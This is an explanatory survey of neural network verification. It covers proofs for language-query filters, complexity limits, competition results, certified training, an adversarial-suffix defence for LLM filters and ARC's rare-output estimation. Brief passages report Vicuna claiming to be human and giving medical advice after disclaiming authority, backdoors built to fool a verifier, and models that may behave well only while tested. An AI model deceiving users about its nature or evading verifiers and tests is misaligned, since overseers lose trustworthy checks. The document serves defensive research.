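Each classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. The competition used 1,080 boxes, with a 20-second limit for each. The best tool resolved all of them, proving the property on 433 (40%) and refuting it on 647, so computation was not the obstacle at this size. The classifiers failed on most boxes even though their designers had trained them adversarially on boxes of this kind.

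### From boxes of numbers back to sentences

Most points in the box are not the embedding of any sentence, a mismatch that Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and three variants sat at (0.1, 0.5), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). The box would run from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second. Its corner at (0.3, 0.5) is not one of the three variants and may not be the embedding of any sentence. A box with 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners.

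The gap between embedded points and sentences weakens both possible verdicts. If the verifier refutes a box, the box contains a point that the classifier gets wrong, but perhaps no sentence that anyone could type maps to that point. If the verifier proves a box, the box may contain hardly any sentences except the ones used to build it. It is hard to tell which sentences a box contains because the embedding has no exact inverse that would turn a region of points back into a set of sentences.

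Casadio and colleagues estimated how much a set of boxes covers by generating many new variants of the original sentences and counting how many fell inside any box. The table gives their results for several kinds of box. The classifiers had ordinary training, and the verifier was incomplete.

| Kind of box | Robot questions: boxes proved | Robot questions: new variants inside a box | Medical queries: boxes proved | Medical queries: new variants inside a box |
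|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box based on all the positive sentences | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| 0.05 either way around each sentence | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.005 either way around each sentence | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Around variants of each sentence | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The smallest boxes have by far the best proof rates, but they are nearly useless because they contain so few of the new variants. For medical queries, they contained 10 of 11,209. Most papers on language verification report only the share of boxes proved, a measure that would favor the smallest boxes.

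Boxes around variants were a real improvement, and better training and verifiers helped further. With adversarial training and a complete verifier, the share of boxes proved rose from 1.8% to 45% for robot questions. For medical queries, training and the strongest verifier raised it from 50.1% to 88%. However, the coverage figures count variants inside any box, including boxes the verifier couldn't prove. The new variants also came from similar edits to the same sentences, so they are a fairly easy test. A question in a user's own words may well fall outside every box.

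It is also unclear who could use such a proof. Anyone who has a particular sentence can compute its embedding and run the classifier on it in a fraction of a second, without a proof. The proof is valuable for sentences that nobody has thought of yet, but nobody can tell in advance whether the embeddings of those sentences will fall inside a proved box.

A box can also contain sentences that don't belong in it. In one message, the user says they like chatting to humans and asks "are you one?" Vicuna rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's embedding lies in a box for which the label has been proved, the classifier is certain to label it incorrectly. Casadio and colleagues argue that specifications in language are more likely to be wrong than those in many other areas of verification,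 because they depend on fallible tools for rephrasing and embedding sentences.

Two people checked a sample of the variants. Of 50 rephrasings by Vicuna from the robot-question data, one annotator judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. They often disagreed about which ones. Some medical rephrasings were odd. Asked to reword "Where did my period go??", Vicuna wrote versions in which the speaker had lost an object and wanted help finding it.

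These errors are tolerable in a filter that catches sensitive questions. If the box contains a harmless question, the user gets an unnecessary reminder that they are talking to a machine. The same error would be much worse in a filter whose boxes are supposed to contain only safe requests, because a dangerous request inside a box would be certified as safe.

### Proofs and statistical bounds for language models

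The safeNLP proofs cover only the classifier, which takes sentence embeddings as input. They don't cover the chatbot behind the filter or the Sentence-BERT model that produces the embeddings. The version of Sentence-BERT used in these experiments has 22 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the classifier. Casadio and colleagues also tried instructing Vicuna to give a fixed reply whenever someone asked about its identity, instead of using a separate filter. Vicuna often failed to do so, and at least five times it said it was human.

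Other work proves properties of actual sentences. Casadio and colleagues describe a method by Jia and colleagues that starts from a list of permitted substitutes for each word. If a ten-word sentence has four substitutes for every word, there are 5^10, or almost ten million, versions of it. Interval arithmetic on the word embeddings can cover all of them at once. Anyone can check whether a given sentence is in this set, but the set leaves out every rewording that changes the sentence's structure, and some of the listed substitutes may change its meaning. Welbl and colleagues used the same kind of bound to prove that a classifier does not become more confident as words are deleted from its input.

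For larger models, researchers have mostly turned to randomised smoothing, which gives a statistical guarantee. The method runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a large enough majority, no change to the input below a certain size can overturn it. The method estimates the majority from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, typically around 0.01%. Researchers have applied this to BERT and to Alpaca, a chatbot-style language model. The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so it doesn't cover a single run of the model on the original text.

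All of these methods certify a label for variations of one given input. Refusal fits this pattern most closely, since "refuses" and "complies" can serve as the two labels. Each certificate would cover a set of rewordings of one harmful request, so developers would need a separate certificate for every other request. Certification would also require a reliable way to distinguish a refusal from a reply that apologizes and then gives the instructions. In the medical tests, Vicuna produced similar replies, which disclaimed any authority to give advice and then gave it.

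Xie and colleagues define fairness exactly, requiring that two inputs differing only in a sensitive feature, such as sex, produce the same output. This works for a network that reads a table with a column for sex. The condition is harder to apply to ordinary text, where a name, a pronoun or a passing remark can reveal a person's sex, and two replies can use different words without treating anyone unfairly. Deciding whether the replies are equivalent requires a judge, as does deciding whether a reply is toxic, so the guarantee is subject to the judge's errors.

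Developers can get a statistical bound without verifying the network by sampling prompts from a fixed distribution and having a judge label the replies. If the judge labels none of the replies to 1,000 independently sampled prompts as toxic, developers can say with 95% confidence that it would label fewer than 0.3% of replies as toxic on that distribution. This bound does not cover prompts chosen by an attacker.

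## How the cost of proof grew with the networks, 2017–2026

Verifiers settled every safeNLP property because the classifiers were tiny. Most networks in use are far larger, but size alone poorly predicts how much computation a proof takes. Complexity theory shows the limits on what any verifier can guarantee in the worst case, and an annual competition records how verifiers perform in practice.

### A logic problem written as a network

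Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into questions about networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or not-b or c", whose variables can each be true or false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause.

Write true as 1 and false as 0. The example clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

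If at least one of the three conditions holds, the quantity inside the ReLU is zero or negative, and the expression equals 1. The clause fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, which makes the quantity inside the ReLU 1 and the expression 0. Adding these expressions gives the number of satisfied clauses.

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, where they have no meaning as truth values. To exclude those inputs, the network computes

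x − ReLU(2x − 1)

for each input x. This is 0 at x = 0, rises to one half at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. If the sum of these expressions over all inputs must be at most 0, every input has to be exactly 0 or 1.

The input region is the box in which each input ranges from 0 to 1, and the property to prove is that no point in the box satisfies all the clauses while keeping that sum at 0. A counterexample is an assignment that satisfies the formula, and a proof shows that no such assignment exists. In Ladner and colleagues' version, a formula with v variables and c clauses needs a network with only v inputs and c + 2v hidden units, so a verifier that was fast on every such network would also be fast on every 3-SAT formula.

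### What NP-completeness leaves open

Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but no known method always finds them quickly. In network verification the solution is a counterexample, which one checks by running the network on it. If P is not equal to NP, as most complexity theorists believe, then no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network. Proofs may be even harder to obtain than counterexamples, because if NP differs from coNP, as is also widely believed, some true properties have no short certificate of any kind.

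These statements are about the hardest cases. The networks people train may not be among them, and developers may be able to steer training away from such cases. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas in the encoding above, with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments, and the time limit averaged less than two minutes. Four of the tools still solved all 100 formulas.

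The obstacle to verifying a fixed network on a bounded input region is the amount of computation required, not undecidability. Rice's theorem says that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. But the theorem concerns programs in general, which may run forever and use unlimited memory, while a fixed network performs a fixed number of steps and stops. On a computer, a bounded region contains finitely many inputs, so trying them all would eventually settle any property that can be evaluated on each input. In exact arithmetic, a ReLU network has finitely many on/off combinations, and a linear program can settle each one.

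The theorem becomes relevant when a network runs in a loop with a memory that can grow without limit, as an idealised AI agent that keeps notes might. Even then, it only rules out a method that works for all such systems, and someone could still prove a property of a particular system.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, accept inputs of varying length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied whether an algorithm can decide if any input makes a given transformer produce a given result. They proved that no algorithm can do this for every transformer of the idealised kind that theorists usually study. Rounding numbers to a fixed width, as real hardware does, makes the problem decidable, but some versions still provably need more than polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP. Fixing a maximum input length also makes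 the problem decidable, because it leaves a finite set of inputs.

### The refuted hypothesis

NP-completeness also leaves open how slow the worst case must be. For years, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero. Through the encoding above, this implied that worst-case verification time grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

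In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis that its AI had found, along with a proof checked by computer in the language Lean, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted another refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found without human input. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis, including the exponential lower bound for verification, lost that support. NP-completeness never relied on the hypothesis and still stands, and P versus NP is still open.

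The refutation does not by itself make verifiers fast. A running time of 2^√n would be enough to refute the hypothesis, yet it grows faster than any polynomial. To use the new algorithm, a verifier would also have to turn a network into a formula, the reverse of what the encoding does. That formula would need variables for the arithmetic on every weight. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units but about 13,000 parameters, so the translation could easily add more work than the better algorithm saves.

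### How far relaxation can go

Practical verifiers rely on relaxations, and for a time it was unclear whether better ones would be enough. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that many fast verifiers approximate the same relaxation, which for ReLU networks is the triangle relaxation. Solving it exactly on image classifiers took more than 22 years of processor time and closed little of the gap between the failures that attacks could find and the robustness that existing verifiers could prove.

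The earlier worked example with two hidden units had the same gap, since the bound on y was 3 and the true maximum was 2. The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of one ReLU, so no convex relaxation that treats the units one at a time can give a tighter bound.

On the 3-SAT networks, the relaxation can never prove that a formula has no solution. The ReLU in x − ReLU(2x − 1) receives a value between −1 and 1, and its sloping line equals x. The relaxed unit may therefore output x, which makes the expression 0 everywhere and removes the requirement that inputs be 0 or 1. If every variable is then one half, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as satisfied. As with the half-on switches, the relaxation allows an impossible attack, and it allows this one for every formula.

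A verifier can get past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases or by adding a cutting plane, which is an inequality that limits several units jointly. In the worked example, h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 holds at every real input, although the triangles alone allow h1 + h2 to reach x1 + 2. Adding this inequality lowers the bound on y from 3 to 2 without any splitting. A team at the University of Illinois leads development of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines cutting planes with branch and bound and runs most of the work on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

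### Training networks to be provable

Christiano had hoped to avoid hard cases by training networks that are easy to verify. Certified training does this by including a verifier's bounds in the training objective. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog a score of 5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". If each pixel can change slightly, the bounds allow the "dog" score to fall to 3 and the "cat" score to rise to 4. Ordinary training would change little, because the network already classifies the original photograph correctly by a wide margin. Certified training compares 3 with 4 and keeps adjusting the weights until the lower bound for "dog" exceeds the upper bound for "cat".

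This pushes the network towards more robust behaviour, and towards computing that behaviour in ways that are easier to bound. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) are the same function for x between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of the first, 0 to 1, but only a looser range of −1 to 2 for the second.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theorem that extends a classic result about what networks can represent. It states that for any network there is another that behaves almost identically and for which even interval arithmetic gives nearly exact bounds. However, the network produced by the known construction is likely to be exponentially large. The theorem supports Christiano's hope that easily verified networks exist, but does not establish whether they can be small enough to use.

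The competition report by Ladner and colleagues includes six image classifiers that represent the state of the art in 2026. Their designer trained them with a method that combines two losses, one based on interval bounds and one based on the worst inputs an attack can find. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and network | Largest change per pixel (of 255 levels) | Correct without attack | Proved correct throughout the box | Undecided |
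|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Same, wider network | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Small colour photographs | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Same, wider network | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Photographs with 200 labels | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Same, wider network | 1 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Provable networks are still much less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which label more than 95% of the small colour photographs correctly. Progress has also been slow. In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues' verifiable network was right on 48.6% of these photographs and provably right on 26.7% for changes of almost the same size as in the third row. Eight years later, both figures are about nine percentage points higher.

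The two networks in the first rows show how the computation needed for proof can affect which network looks better. The wider one is more accurate, but its proved share is 5.8 points lower and its undecided share is 7.8 points higher. The extra timeouts may account for the whole gap in proved share, but finding out would take more computation. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts timed out, using more than 800 hours in total. Ladner and colleagues warn that better certified training has limited practical value if the guarantees take too much computation to establish.

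Like the 2018 results, these are only partial evidence about Christiano's proposal, because image robustness is not the kind of easy property he had in mind. But certified training is the most developed attempt to make networks' properties provable, and after years of work it still greatly reduces accuracy on tiny images.

### What verifiers could settle in 2025 and 2026

The competition gives each benchmark a total time budget, typically six hours, and runs every tool on rented machines of equal cost. The table shows the share of properties that α,β-CROWN settled by proof or counterexample.

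| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic "lattice" networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100% | 95% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
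| Photographs with 100 labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% | 80% |
| Photographs with 200 labels | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Traffic signs, with most weights limited to ±1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 95.6% | 80% |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% | 100% |

Changes from one year to the next are only a rough measure of progress. Some benchmarks use different properties each year, and the organisers have said they would like to add benchmarks designed for tracking progress. The shares also depend on how the designers chose the properties. For both sets of photographs and for the vision transformers, the designers removed images on which a fast method succeeds at once, so the share over all images would be higher. The traffic-sign result is weaker than it looks, because the tools settled properties only by finding counterexamples and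 proved none in either year.

In 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties (94%) in the main track's 24 benchmarks. Almost a third of the properties came from safeNLP, so the overall figure mostly reflects small networks. Much of the success also depended on heavy search. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, looks for a counterexample, computes bounds without splitting into cases, and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982.

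The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which settled 3,108 properties. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. AI has evidently made good verifiers much easier to write. The difficult cases still remain, however, since Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques and did slightly worse than α,β-CROWN on the photographs with 100 labels and on the vision transformers.

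### Why a network with 138 million parameters can be easier than one with 70,000

VGG-16 is about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of its properties. There were only 18, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes each, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers. The input regions also differed, and those for VGG-16 ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 input numbers. When only one pixel can vary, most units are stable, so the verifier has few cases to split even in a large network.

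The number of inputs matters for a similar reason. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 of the 2^100 conceivable on/off combinations can occur. Further layers can create more regions, but having few inputs still limits their number. This helps explain why verifiers can handle some networks with tens of millions of parameters but only two or five inputs.

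But small networks can be hard to verify. The drone benchmark's network has only 275 parameters, but the properties to be checked cover broad ring-shaped regions of the drone's possible states instead of tiny boxes. In 2026, the two best tools settled all 80 properties, and the next best settled 9.

The same function can even be made harder to verify on purpose. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units are unstable. For instance, suppose a unit receives a value z that always lies between 1 and 3. It is always active, so it outputs z and needs no split. But z also equals

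ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

and both of these units are unstable. Replacing one with the other changes nothing about the network's behaviour and gives the verifier two more units to split. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the properties in a benchmark built this way. It settled all of them in 2026, on a smaller set.

### Transformers

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers, while large language models have dozens. The designers made the competition networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The networks label only about 60% of small photographs correctly, and the properties allow each pixel to change by one brightness level out of 255. Even so, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the properties undecided in both years.

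Much of the difficulty in verifying transformers comes from attention, the mechanism that computes how much each part of the input should influence each other part. A ReLU network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input and then passes the products through the softmax function. Bounds on such products loosen quickly. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x² lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent and gives a range of −1 to 1.

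Straight-line bounds retain some of the connection, but there are several to choose from. If p and q each lie between −1 and 1, then pq is always at least p + q − 1 and at least −p − q − 1. The first bound is tighter when p + q is positive, and the second when it is negative. Any weighted average of the two is also valid, and the best weights depend on how the rest of the network uses the product. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed two families of adjustable bounds for such products, one of which interpolates between earlier bounds. Their methods verified many properties that existing methods could not, and on interval bounds the advantage grew with the depth of the network. This is encouraging for deeper transformers, because looseness in one layer feeds into the next.

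Case splitting also works less well here. An unstable ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, but a product or a softmax stays curved however often a verifier splits its range, and each split only narrows the gap between the curve and its bounds. Repeated splitting will eventually prove a property that holds with some slack, but it isn't guaranteed to finish in general, because there is no finite list of on/off combinations to work through as there is with ReLUs.

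### Verdicts that were wrong

In 2026 one tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but the benchmark could hardly reveal false claims of proof because its designers had removed nearly all properties with known counterexamples. The organisers also penalised ACT ten times on other benchmarks.

A similar doubt arose in 2024, when the developers of α,β-CROWN discovered that a rival verifier, Marabou, was unsound on the same kind of network. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the way Marabou passed the last part of its work to the commercial optimiser Gurobi. On problems where counterexamples were expected, Gurobi could report that the constraints had no solution, which Marabou would treat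 as proof that no counterexample existed.

Rounding is another source of error. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 10^16 + 1 comes out as 10^16, because the format cannot store the last digit. So (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute different outputs for the same network. Kaulen and colleagues encountered this in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another.

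The organizers scored the competition twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. On the photographs with 100 labels, a tool called NNV had declared 190 of 200 properties proved, although another tool had reported counterexamples to 29. NNV received no penalties under the strict scoring and 19 under the lenient scoring. Its developers had included a statistical method for larger networks, which may explain some of these verdicts.

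The 2026 rules are meant to separate the two kinds of mistake. A counterexample must meet the input conditions exactly. If its output also violates the property exactly, it refutes any other tool's claim of a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but other tools are not penalized. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the reference computation used to check the output also rounds its numbers.

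A verifier can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the true value always stays between them. This takes extra time and works better on ordinary processors than on graphics processors. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, guarantees sound rounding only on ordinary processors.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) deliberately built networks whose rounding errors made the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues give wrong results. They could add a backdoor to any network, so that a hidden pattern in the input changed its behaviour, and the verifier did not detect it. Tiny random changes to the weights defeated this trick, but the researchers suspected that others exist. This matters for alignment because developers who keep training a network until a verifier accepts it also select for networks that the verifier wrongly accepts,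 even if nobody intends to exploit its errors.

SoundnessBench tests for wrong proofs directly, using hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. In 2025, all 50 of its properties were false. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all of them, while NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 as proved and CORA 18. A new version in 2026 mixed true and false properties, and α,β-CROWN received its only main-track penalty on it. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty that year, though not necessarily for a false proof, since tools also lose points for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. One new tool received 955 penalties, many of them because a late bug invalidated its counterexamples.

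The organisers' long-term answer is to require every tool to output its proof, so that a separate and much simpler program can check it. Users would then need to trust the checker instead of the verifier's optimised code. These proofs can be very long because they must cover every case the verifier split the problem into. The checker must also handle rounding correctly.

### The largest language models with a proof

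One can prove properties of any deterministic language model, whatever its size, over a short list of prompts by running it on each prompt and checking the output. A proof becomes useful when there are too many inputs to try.

Proofs that follow the computation through the network are still limited to small models. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) certified transformers with up to 12 layers that classify sentences as positive or negative. Their proofs cover every way of replacing words with listed synonyms, even when a sentence has too many combinations to test. Neither these transformers nor any of the models in the competition's benchmarks write text.

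A proof can cover a much larger model if it doesn't depend on the weights. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model whose smallest version has 7 billion parameters, as a filter for harmful requests. Attackers can often get a harmful request past such a filter by adding odd-looking text at the end. The defence runs the filter on the full request, then again with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the request if the filter flags any version.

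If the filter recognises a harmful request without any additions, the defence is certain to reject the same request with up to 20 word pieces added, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows about 10^90 such additions, and the proof covers all of them with 21 runs of the filter. In tests, the guarantee applied to more than 90% of the harmful requests.

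The proof treats the 7 billion parameters as a black box, so it applies to the procedure around the model and not to what the model computes. It also covers only text added at the end. If the attacker can insert word pieces anywhere, the defence has to try every way of removing them, and the number of runs grows very quickly. The proof gives no guarantee against a harmful request in new words, which the filter may fail to recognise.

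## Weaker substitutes for proof, 2022–2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted methods that use a model's parameters, which the proof about the Llama 2 filter did not. It has described its work as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. From 2022 its researchers still aimed to reason about all inputs at once, but replaced proof with a best guess that later arguments can overturn. Another group, funded by ARC, still used proof, but only to establish a lower bound on the share of inputs that a network gets right.

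### Independent until shown otherwise

Proving that two events never happen together requires ruling out every possible connection between them. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) observed that a reasonable estimate of the probability that they do requires much less. Someone who knows only how likely each event is can multiply the two probabilities, then revise the estimate if a connection turns up.

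Their main example comes from prime numbers. Near 10,000, about one whole number in nine is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would hold for about one number in 85, so there should be roughly one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. But if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other connections lower the estimate, and the net effect of all the known ones is to raise it about 30% above the original. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 initially predicts one pair per 85 numbers, but the estimate falls to zero once we account for the fact that one of the two must be even.

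The same thing can happen in the two-unit network from the earlier worked example. Suppose every input in the square is equally likely, and the system fails if both hidden units exceed 1.5. Each unit exceeds 1.5 on 1/32 of the square, so the default estimate is 1/32 × 1/32, or about one in a thousand. Someone then points out that x1 is half of z1 + z2, so x1 would also have to exceed 1.5, which is outside the square. The estimate drops to zero, and in this case the argument is also a proof.

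A correction can also raise the estimate, which matters more for safety. If two filters each miss one harmful request in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that one in a million gets past both. But if half of each filter's misses are requests in a cipher that neither can read, the estimate rises to about one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher.

Christiano and his co-authors wanted a program, which they called a heuristic estimator, to make such estimates. It takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and always returns a number, whereas a proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The estimator has to accept several arguments because a later one can undermine an earlier one.

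They listed properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, its estimates should agree with whatever has been proved, and irrelevant arguments should not change them. When no argument connects two quantities, its estimate of their product should equal the product of its estimates. Simple candidates fail. One always uses the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper limits. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing more provable about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) equals 1, so their sum is 1, but the midpoint rule estimates each at one half, for a total of 2.

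Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all the properties, and finding one was their main open problem. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates for some kind of network are too low, those estimates should already be higher.

Even a good estimator would give no guarantee in a particular case. A valid argument can make an estimate worse. In the primes example, noticing that x + 2 is odd doubles the first guess and moves it further from the final figure. ARC relies instead on a conjecture called the no-coincidence principle, which holds that whenever a network does something that the default estimate makes very unlikely, there is a structural reason that someone could in principle supply as an argument.

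### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned this into a task with measurable results. Given a model M, an exactly defined distribution of inputs x and a yes-or-no property C of the output, estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]

when the probability is too small for sampling to detect. Hubinger's formula approximates the same kind of probability through descriptions of situations.

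The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or capital letters after "She screamed:". The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. For each model and kind of text, the researchers picked 256 tokens for which this event had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running the model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs.

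Two of the four methods were forms of importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is drawn 1,000 times as often as it would naturally occur, an event on it counts as a thousandth of an event. One method favours word pieces that individually push the model towards the target. The other changes an input one piece at a time, so it can also find combinations that work together. Both have to find actual inputs on which the event happens.

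The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need such inputs. The more sophisticated one records the model's last internal vector on ordinary inputs and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part.

As a toy example, suppose that each part is a single number, that the event happens when the parts add up to at least 10, and that three runs give the pairs (6, 2), (0, 5) and (0, −1). No pair reaches 10, but the 6 from the first run and the 5 from the second add up to 11. One of the nine possible combinations therefore triggers the event, so the estimate is 1/9. Similarly, 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to register an event with a probability of one in a billion.

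Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs about 1.4 and one ten times too low about 6.7, so the score penalises false reassurance more heavily.

Both forms of importance sampling beat both forms of extrapolation. The extrapolation method that combines parts came third, and the one that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score came last. This last method did barely better than always guessing the best single constant, which is about all that plain sampling can do here. In the online exchange *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi pointed out that the method inspired by ARC's ideas had lost to the baseline. He called this a negative but not conclusive result for the agenda.

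The task was also much easier than the one that matters for safety. Developers could filter out a single dangerous word, whereas a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of outputs and actions. Wu and Hilton note that C can be more complicated than it looks, such as "GPT-4, when asked, finds a bug in the code that M wrote". But then GPT-4's mistakes carry over into the estimate, just as mistakes in a learned specification carry over into a proof that relies on it.

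*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes up the same problem with new scoring rules and a method that breaks a rare event into stages. If a tenth of inputs reach the first stage, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, nine stages are enough for a one-in-a-billion event. Wu and Hilton had noted that an earlier method of this type, for image classifiers, still needed to find inputs on which the event occurs.

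### Training where sampling shows no failures

Wu and Hilton remained more interested in extrapolation than in the methods that had outperformed it, because of how developers could use it in training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, which has no examples to train on if the search finds no failures.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates what an estimate could add. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, each holds on one input in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10^18. Seeing one by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million. If a training step halves the frequency of one condition, the estimate also halves. A sample of a million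 runs would almost certainly contain no catastrophes before or after the step, so it could not show whether the step had helped.

An estimate can also work where searching is impractical. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output. Wu and Hilton observe that the probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the bits as random, which gives 2^−256.

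Training may lower the estimate without lowering the risk. In the example with three conditions, the estimate would also fall if each condition became rarer but they began to occur together for a reason the estimator doesn't account for. A sound verifier can't underestimate the risk in this way.

### Estimates without samples

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The method must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it cannot rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC illustrates this with a network that takes n bits and outputs 1 on all hundred inputs checked, although a simple argument from its structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would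 be 100/2^n, counting the checked inputs as 1 and the rest as 0. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimate should be 1 only once that explanation has been found.

This makes sense for a model that may behave well only while someone is testing it.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved the goal for some networks with random weights. The two-unit network shows the basic idea. If x1 and x2 each follow a standard bell curve instead of being spread evenly over a square, then z1 and z2 follow bell curves with variance 2, and a formula gives the average of each ReLU's output as 1/√π, or about 0.56. This puts the average of y at about 1.13 without running the network. Ten thousand random runs would typically give an estimate off by about 0.01.

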